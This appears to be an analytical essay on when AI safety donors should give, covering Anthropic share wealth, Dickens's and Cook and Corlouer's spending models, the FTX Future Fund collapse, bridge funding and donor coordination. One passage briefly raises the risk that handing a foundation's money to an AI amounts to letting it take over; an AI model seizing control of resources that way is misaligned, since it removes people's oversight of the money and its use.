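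But a smaller share of a much larger total can still do more good. With $2 billion of new money, waiting either halves the donor's impact or more than doubles it, depending on how quickly the value of extra funding falls. The last column is more accurate if AI can replace staff, because the hundredth project may then be nearly as easy to run as the tenth. The column before it is more accurate if projects still depend on a few trusted people.

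Politics fits Manifund's argument best, because a boom in AI shares would also give the opponents of AI regulation more to spend.

Waiting looks better if AI shares crash. If Anthropic's shares fell 80% and the new donors' giving shrank from $2 billion a year to $400 million, money saved outside the AI industry would be unusually valuable, both to new projects and to groups whose main donors had lost most of their wealth. That is a reason to keep a reserve in something other than AI shares.

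### What AI labor may not speed up

MacAskill worries that his reasoning fails if good philanthropy depends on learning from the world one step at a time. For example, a foundation might make a round of grants, see which projects work, and use the results to choose the next round. If each project takes nine months and each review takes three, four rounds take four years. AI might cut each review to a day, but if the projects involve winning officials' trust or waiting for a legislature to act, four rounds would still take about three years. A donor who saves everything until the intelligence explosion might not have time for even one round.

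Carol N makes a similar point about organizations, which need time to work out what to do and earn trust. She also doubts that donors can easily jump from small gifts to huge ones, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic case of someone who did. Manifund thinks ordinary donations already do much of the preparation MacAskill wants, because they start organizations and give funders practice. How much they do depends on the grant. Paying for a deputy director at an evaluator leaves the evaluator better able to use a large gift in 2029, but paying for one more paper about a current model may not.

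Forethought's researchers accept that some preparation has to start early. Their *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and so is more valuable if advanced AI is further away. Even a donor who expects a long wait would therefore lose something by putting off all such work.

For AI safety, the plan to rely on AI labor is partly circular. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually "offload" running a foundation to "some aligned AI". Carol N replies that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. A donor could safely hand over that much only after researchers had solved much of the problem the money was meant to solve. The plan works better where people can check the results, as with software that comes with a proof of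 its security.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quotes under the Manifund reply, objects more strongly. He expects that by the time the investments have grown, either humanity will have lost, or funding will be abundant and the best chances to help will be gone. He also says investing in AI may speed up the problem. That effect is probably small for publicly traded shares, since most of the money goes to the previous owner.

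Carol N thinks people disagree partly because they have different goals. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could range from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that aiming for the best outcomes matters more than preventing extinction. Donors may have more influence over those outcomes once the intelligence explosion has begun. Someone who funds AI safety mainly to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to wait until then to give.

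### What a year of waiting can teach

In an online discussion about whether AI-company staff should sell their shares and donate, one participant used invented numbers to show what a year of extra information might be worth. In this example, giving $1 to the participant's favorite project today does as much good as giving it $1.70 in a year. But the participant might find a better project by then, so $1.40 that can go to any project next year does as much good as $1.70 committed to the original one. Investing for a year therefore has to return 40%, rather than 70%, to match giving now.

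In this example, the freedom to choose makes next year's dollar worth 21% more, about what a one-in-five chance of finding a project twice as good would add. A donor who started last month may be more likely to find such a project than one who has studied the field for years.

The main reply is that donors also learn by spending. By the end of 2027, everyone will know more about what Anthropic's employees fund and what the new Congress has done about AI, whatever an early donor does. But nobody will know whether a new kind of organization works unless someone funds one. If a $1 million experiment helped later donors spend $2 billion a year even 0.1% better, it would be worth another $2 million a year to them. For that to happen, the early donor would also have to pay for an honest evaluation and publish it, which training programs have rarely done.

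One donor in the same discussion had put much of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, and regretted it a year later after deciding that the best opportunities were not charities. This shows the value of keeping money flexible. Someone replied that the donor had only postponed deciding where to give, and might have discovered political giving sooner if they had tried to choose a recipient from the start.

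*we need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early is a small mistake compared with giving too late. This is right if waiting means the money arrives after the important decisions, when it may achieve nothing, but not if giving early means missing a tenfold gain or funding a project that later turns out to be harmful.

While they wait, donors can also come to prefer other causes or spending the money on themselves. If a donor has a 5% chance each year of abandoning the plan, about 23% of the money will be lost to AI safety on average after five years. MacAskill and Davidson discuss preventing this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. But the stricter the constitution, the less the foundation can use what it learns by waiting.

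### Dickens's model

Dickens built a simple model to decide how much of his own donor-advised fund to give away each year. It assumes his money will be useless once transformative AI arrives, and that he would ideally give the same amount every year until then. He would give 20% of his starting wealth a year if he knew transformative AI would arrive in five years, and 10% if he knew it would arrive in ten.

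When the two dates are equally likely, he applies one plan to each half of the money. He then gives 15% in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. More generally, if p(N) is the probability that transformative AI arrives after N years, the share to give in year t is

sum of p(N) / N, over every N from t upwards

With a median of seven years until transformative AI, the model's schedule is to donate about 20% of the money in the first year and less in each later year. The first-year figure is higher than one-seventh (14%) because an early arrival would require much faster giving, while a late arrival would allow only slightly slower giving. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since every year without transformative AI changes the probabilities.

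The first-year share depends heavily on the arrival date. If the spread of possible dates scales with the median, shortening the median from seven years to three and a half doubles the share to about 40%, and lengthening it to fourteen years cuts the share to about 10%.

Dickens's model assumes equal yearly spending because he was unsure whether the compounding benefits of early grants outweighed the better information available for later ones, so it can't settle that question. It also omits investment returns, but this matters less than it seems to if each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good. In that case, tenfold growth adds the same benefit whether the donor saved a lot or a little, so it gives no reason to save more. If the value of extra spending falls more slowly, as it might with AI labor, high returns favor saving.

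The 2026 model's other big omission is what other people give. In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020), Dickens compared several simple models and found no strong overall case for either choice. Giving later looked better when nobody else was funding the work, but growth in other people's spending favored giving now. Adding the expected new wealth to the 2026 model would therefore probably raise the first-year share above 20%.

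Dickens's answers have changed a lot with his assumptions. His 2021 model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, recommended spending about 3% a year once the median date for human-level AI was within a few decades. It included investment returns and assumed that money left over after human-level AI arrived would still be useful. The 2026 model does neither and uses a much earlier median date.

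### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate the best schedule instead of assuming equal giving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. If M is the funder's money, r is its growth rate, and x and y are yearly spending on research and influence, then

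change in M per year = rM − x − y

Spending builds up research and influence, but with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to the research it produces. Research and influence also decay, and without new spending influence would halve in about 2.8 years. The levels of both when AGI arrives determine the chance that it goes well. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across the possible arrival dates.

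The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success, respectively, if AGI had arrived in 2022. The text gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
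| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | 5–9% |

The arrival date matters most here too. The top row uses a median of 2030, which was eight years away in 2022, so it is the best comparison for Dickens's 20% first-year share, which is based on a seven-year median. Both spending rates are faster than Manifund's proposal, which averages roughly 9 to 15% of the starting budget a year. Good timing also matters more when AGI is near. The best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a 2050 median.

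In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate was higher when the funder's money grew faster. They assumed growth of 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%, and the best rate fell when they tried slower growth. A funder who expects to be rich later has less need to save, especially if extra money will achieve little by then. Starting with ten times as much money only about doubled the model's measure of success. That makes it hard to justify saving for a tenfold gain, unless AI makes it much easier to use large sums well.

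The model cannot be used to test that possibility properly, because its diminishing returns stay fixed over time. It includes a final period in which everyone knows AGI is about to arrive, but Cook guessed that doubling research spending in that period would add only about 4% to the research done. MacAskill and Davidson expect almost the opposite, because by then AI researchers could turn money into work quickly.

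The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had spent no more than five minutes on some of them. When he later varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year, though he ran few simulations. A reviewer warned that the model had errors large enough to make its exact percentages unreliable.

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it left out research paid for by others. The model also treats new donors as steady growth in the funder's existing money. They acknowledged that this fits badly when most of the growth comes from new people with a lot of capital, as is now the case in AI safety. A single funder would spread its spending over several years to avoid wasting money in any one of them. Someone with $100,000 barely changes the total in any year, so they have much less reason to spread out their giving and more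 reason to give in the year when an extra dollar does the most good.

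## Should early donors fund only what cannot wait?

Donors who give now still have to choose between projects. One proposal is that they fund only opportunities that will disappear before the new money arrives and leave the rest to later donors.

1. Later donors will have far more money than early donors.
2. Later donors will pay for the work that can wait.
3. Nobody can pay for an opportunity that has already passed.

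Some people doubt that the money will exist, pointing to revocable pledges or a volatile share price. Others accept that it will exist but doubt that it will fund everything early donors leave behind, because of conflicts of interest and the rules on political gifts. Donors can also misjudge which opportunities will expire, as the postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act showed.

Even if all three premises are true, early donors should not necessarily fund *only* urgent work. The best urgent project may be excellent but the tenth-best poor, and a good research team may need money to survive until later donors arrive. Donors also react to one another, so a rule that works for one donor may fail when everyone follows it.

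### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose an early donor has $10 million and gives x million to urgent work and 10 − x million to work that can wait. Each kind does good equal to the square root of its total funding, so four times the money does twice the good. With probability p, later donors add $90 million to the work that can wait. Otherwise they add nothing. The expected good is

√x + p√(100 − x) + (1 − p)√(10 − x)

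The donor does best when one more dollar is expected to do the same good in either place:

1/√x = p/√(100 − x) + (1 − p)/√(10 − x)

If p is 0, the donor should split the money evenly. If p is 1, the equation gives x = 50, which is more than the donor has, so all $10 million should go to urgent work. The table shows the best x, in millions of dollars, for these and two other values of p, and how it changes under two different assumptions.

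| Chance that later donors arrive | Basic model | Urgent work does half as much good | New urgent work appears next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |

In the basic model, the donor should give everything to urgent work only if later donors are certain to arrive, but that is partly because the square root makes the first dollar for any kind of work extremely valuable. If other people have already given $1 million to the work that can wait, the donor should give everything to urgent work once p exceeds about 76%.

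The quality of urgent projects matters about as much as the probability that later donors will arrive. A donor who thinks that probability is 80% should give urgent work $9.3 million if it does as much good as the alternative, but only $6.7 million if it does half as much.

Holding back the rest of the money until p is known makes no difference in the basic model, because by then the urgent project has gone and the money has only one use. Holding money back matters much more if new urgent projects keep appearing. The last column assumes that next year brings another urgent project as good as this year's, and that the donor will know by then whether later donors have arrived. At 80%, the donor spends $4.6 million now and keeps $5.4 million. If later donors arrive, the whole reserve goes to the new urgent project. If they don't, the donor splits it between that project and the work that can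 wait. On average, about 95% of the money still goes to urgent work, but less than half of the money is spent this year.

### How likely is the money, and when?

For any one project, p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shares keep most of their value, an 80% chance that their owners then give in time, and a 70% chance that enough of the money goes to this kind of work. Then p is only about 50%, even though each step is likely.

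Changes in the share price alone can move the value of the company's and employees' commitments by more than the AI safety field spends in a year. Canelakes reported that these commitments lost about $12 billion in value between the Thursday of the listing and the following Monday's close. That loss is more than six times what the main AI safety funders may give in 2026.

The date the money arrives matters too. A project that can wait until late 2027 may not survive until 2030, so p should be the chance that money reaches the project while it is still worth doing. Money that stays in a donor-advised fund until 2031 doesn't count toward p for a project that needs it in 2028.

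In the model, the reliability of later funding matters more than its size, so a modest gift that a later donor has firmly promised can free more early money for urgent work than a much larger one that may never come. If later donors were certain to add just $10 million, the early donor should give everything to urgent work. If there were a 50% chance that they would add $90 million, the early donor should give only $7.5 million to urgent work.

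### The FTX Future Fund

People have planned around money like this before. The FTX Future Fund funded work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's team announced that they had resigned and probably could not honor their commitments.

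Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had not yet paid. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He couldn't find any and left the next day.

A participant in a later online discussion recalled that many people had quit jobs they held to earn money to donate, and had started AI safety organizations instead. He guessed that hundreds of people may have made career decisions that were hard to reverse. When the money disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the same funding as before, so good applicants found it harder to get grants.

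Even people who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because US bankruptcy courts can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans, and funded affected organizations separately.

A group that hires ten people because of a promised donation still has to pay them if the money doesn't arrive. FTX collapsed because of fraud, and there is no sign of anything similar at Anthropic, but donors can also change their minds or lose 80% of their wealth. An early donor who persuades someone to leave a job should therefore give the group the first year or two of that person's salary up front, and not expect later donors to provide it.

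### Bridge funding

Work that can wait often depends on people who need funding now. A study of how AI models represent information may be just as useful in 2028 as in 2027, but the researchers who would do it need salaries in the meantime. If their organization closes, they will take other jobs.

Suppose a group costs $2 million a year, will run out of money in mid-2027, and has a 70% chance of a large grant at the start of 2028. Bridge funding for the six months between would cost $1 million. If the group closes, the later donor will have to build a new team, which might take two years and $4 million to work as well as the old one. The bridge therefore saves later donors $2.8 million on average. If a dollar achieves half as much once the new money arrives, that saving is worth $1.4 million today. On these assumptions, the bridge is worth funding if the chance of the later grant is above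 50%, even if the group achieves nothing in those six months.

This example assumes that the new team achieves very little in its first two years and that the old staff take their knowledge elsewhere. If most of them joined other AI safety groups, closing the organization would do much less harm. A group whose work has disappointed its funders is also less likely to get the later grant, so the same calculation gives a reason not to rescue it.

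Small funders can afford to give small groups bridge funding. Manifund lists two such grants to Lyptus Research, of $100,000 and $50,000, that its regrantors made in April 2026. But a larger funder may delay its decision if it knows that someone else will cover the gap.

### When each donor waits for the other

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes this problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill all of a charity's funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can give her money to something else. The same is true of Bob, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. The dilemma exists only because they disagree about how to use the money they save. If Alice trusted Bob to spend the money he saved well, she wouldn't mind filling the gap herself.

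Good projects can fail this way even when every donor likes them. Suppose a project needs $1 million, and two donors each think it would do three times as much good as their own second choice. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice, and they can't talk to each other. If each has a two-thirds chance of paying, neither can do better by changing their plan, but there is a one-in-nine chance that nobody pays. With ten such donors, that chance rises to about 30%, because each relies more on the others to pay.

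Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls the problem "funder chicken" and says it makes fundraising a slog. In the comments, a reader recalled that some grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. This is sensible for each grantmaker, but the project may get nothing if Coefficient Giving declines.

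Donors can also wait for each other because some are more patient than others. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Philip Trammell (2021) studied donors who support the same cause but care about the future to different degrees. In the simplest cases, the less patient donors do all the early spending and the more patient ones do all the later spending. The less patient donors have what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage" because they can spend everything in the period they care about most, knowing that the others will pay for what comes afterwards.

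*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes the same situation from the patient donor's side. If a large funder already pays for everything that meets a donor's very high standards, the donor's gift would add nothing, so saving is better.

This supports the idea that early donors should specialize in early needs. But the donors in Trammell's model spend on a single good that they can buy at any time, so none of their opportunities expire. The donors also never break promises. The model predicts what donors with different priorities will do, but both groups might do better if they agreed on a schedule.

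People may also fill gaps less readily than theory predicts. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, had pairs of people contribute to a shared fund, at the same time or one after the other. In theory, the person who goes first can give little and rely on the other to make up the difference. In one version of the game, taking turns did reduce total giving, but those who went first gained less than predicted. A two-person laboratory game is very different from a billion-dollar field, but the result gives early donors a reason not to assume that later donors will fund whatever they skip.

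### Paying early funders back

One remedy is to return the money to whoever acted first. Under SFF's speculation grants program, about 40 people can recommend quick grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million, sometimes within a week of an application. A later funding round judges each grant, and the fund refills the recommender's budget according to how good the grant was. In the program's example, Alice recommends a $50,000 grant from a $200,000 budget, leaving $150,000. The later round values the grant at $33,000 relative to the best dollar in the round, and the funder has chosen to triple such values. Alice gets $99,000 back, which brings the budget to $249,000.

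Alice never owns this money, so good judgment earns her more influence. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a simpler version in which the first money a project wins in the next round refills the budget of whoever funded it early. If a grantor gives $10,000 and the round later awards the project $60,000, the project receives $50,000 more and the grantor has $10,000 to use again.

Rebates let a small fund make more grants. If half of its money comes back each time, $1 million can eventually pay for $2 million of grants. Rebates also reverse the incentive behind funder chicken, because a small funder now gains by backing a project that a larger one is likely to support. But for the same reason, they do little for projects that larger funders will never support, such as a campaign for a pause. A grantmaker who wants a bigger budget may learn to predict what the larger funder will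 support instead of looking for projects it has missed.

Manifund would like to go further and treat early donations more like investments in startups. Its example is Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and later merged into Resolution. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant and calculates that the first donors' stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That would repay everything its regranting program had spent. But the 20% is a guess, Manifund chose the example because it succeeded, and the size of Resolution's grant doesn't measure how much good it did. A funder that paid rebates on this basis would reward early donors for picking groups that are good at raising money.

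### Swaps and loans

Donors with different priorities can also trade. Suppose Bob wants to support global health and doubts that AI will be dangerous soon, while Alice wants to support AI safety now but won't have cash until later. Bob could give $100,000 to AI safety in 2027 if Alice promises to give $160,000 to global health in 2030. If money for global health is equally useful in both years, Bob gains if the chance that Alice pays is above 62.5%. But health projects can also lose value with delay. Such trades depend on trust as well, because few people would want to sue a friend over a promised donation.

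Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* applies the idea to shares. An employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS contributes $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic's match raises it to $100,000. An outside donor then pays MATS in cash and takes over the financial interest in the stock, which stays in a charitable account until someone can sell it. Anthropic was worth $60 billion when the proposal was written. Its valuation has since risen 25-fold, so the stock would now be worth over $2 million, even after some dilution from new shares. The outside donor would control that money instead of the employee. AI safety loses nothing if they have the same priorities, but it loses a great deal if the outside donor spends the gain on something else.

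Such deals may be hard to arrange before mid-May 2027 because lock-up agreements usually restrict them. By then, most employees will be able to give their shares directly.

A loan is simpler. An employee who borrows $100,000 in January 2027 at 10% a year and repays it in June pays about $4,200 in interest. That is cheap if waiting would cut the project's value by a third. But if the share price falls 60%, someone who borrowed $100,000 against $200,000 of stock can't fully repay the loan from that stock. Company rules may also forbid borrowing against shares. A commenter on *What do we know about AI company employee giving* wrote that OpenAI's staff may not borrow against their OpenAI shares. Money already in a donor-advised fund can't repay a personal loan, so a borrower needs unpledged shares or enough salary to cover the debt.

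### Saying in advance what a funder will cover

The easiest remedy is for large funders to announce their plans, but its effect depends on what they announce. The table shows how much an extra dollar from a small donor adds to a charity's total under four rules a large funder could follow, while the charity still has a funding gap.

| Large funder's rule | What an extra dollar adds |
|---|---|
| Wait, then fill whatever gap remains | Nothing |
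| Give half, wait, then fill half of the remaining gap | 50 cents |
| Give a fixed share whatever others do | $1 |
| Match every gift one for one | $2 |

A funder that fills every gap makes small donors' choices meaningless. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought it might take donors a couple of years to notice. The funder could therefore believe this approach was working when other donors were about to leave. As a compromise, Ali suggested filling part of the remaining gap.

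Matching encourages small donors more, but it lets them decide where the large funder's money goes. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) chose fixed shares, except for the most valuable gaps. It recommended that Good Ventures fill all of those, for $24.9 million that year, and pay for about half of everything else that was good enough once those were included. The total was about $44.4 million. GiveWell said it was not fully satisfied with this approach, and Good Ventures replaced it with an overall budget in 2016. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, a critique, argued that Good Ventures' fair share was probably more than 80%, given the difference in size.

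AI safety funders publish less about their plans than this. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tells applicants who is funding what, but it commits no one to anything. A more useful statement would name an amount, a date and a condition, such as "we will pay 40% of this group's budget through 2028, whatever others give." It should also say what the funder has decided not to support. If the OpenAI Foundation or a group of Anthropic's employees made even a modest commitment of this kind to technical research, early donors could move more of their own money to urgent work.

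A vague promise may be worse than none, because other donors may withdraw before the promised money is secured. Habryka's platform discourages such promises by asking funders to lock in their final amounts and banning anyone who fails to pay within two months.

### A small donor

Someone with $20,000 can't noticeably change the total for either kind of work, so they don't need to split their gift as the model recommends and can give it all to whichever use is best. If later donors would double the funding for work that can wait, the same square-root rule implies that an extra dollar there would do about 71% as much good as it does without them. If there is an 80% chance of that doubling, an urgent project is the better choice as long as it does at least about 77% as much good per dollar as the work that can wait would do without later donors. If funding would grow tenfold instead, the threshold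 falls to 45%.

A small donor should therefore usually choose urgent work, but needn't fund a poor project just because it has a deadline. Eligible donors can give to political candidates. Others can help pay for bridge funding or a new project, perhaps through a regrantor. According to *Regranting in 2026*, four regrantors together supplied Timaeus's first $143,000, so even successful early grants can come from several modest contributions. If nothing urgent looks good, dilution is still a reason to give to a strong charity now.

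### A foundation

A foundation with $10 million a year is large enough that it can run out of good urgent projects and other donors may react to its decisions. It should pay in full for the best opportunities that would otherwise expire, and cover a fixed share of the budgets of good projects that can wait. GiveWell's 2015 rule was similar, but it based full funding on value rather than deadlines.

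The foundation should also keep a reserve for next year's urgent projects and for bridge funding. If it expects good urgent projects to keep appearing, it can reasonably spend about half its money now, even if most of the total eventually goes to urgent work. Before it leaves a group to later donors, it should ask those donors whether and when they will take over. GiveWell recommended "exit grants", which reduce support gradually so that the recipient can adjust. If a foundation stops funding groups in early 2027 because Anthropic's employees are about to become rich, the groups it expects those employees to fund could close.

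### An employee who can already sell some shares

The case for funding only what can't wait is strongest for AI-company employees, because they will also be among the later donors. Suppose an Anthropic employee has $200,000 from the company's share sale in early 2026 and expects to have $5 million to give after the lock-up. The employee can pay for projects that can wait until June 2027 then, so all of the $200,000 can go to things that can't wait, such as a lobbying group preparing for the spring state sessions or six months' salary for a founder.

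The employee still faces the risk of a crash, but can judge their own intentions better than anyone else. They should also keep the $200,000 out of a donor-advised fund until they have chosen a recipient. One employee who had pledged half of their equity to charities later wrote that the pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the tax advantages and the company match.

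If an evaluator needs funding urgently but refuses money from AI-company staff, those staff could tell friends outside the industry about its funding gap. Employees who plan to support a group after the lock-up should tell it how much they intend to give and when, and say plainly that it shouldn't hire anyone until the money arrives.
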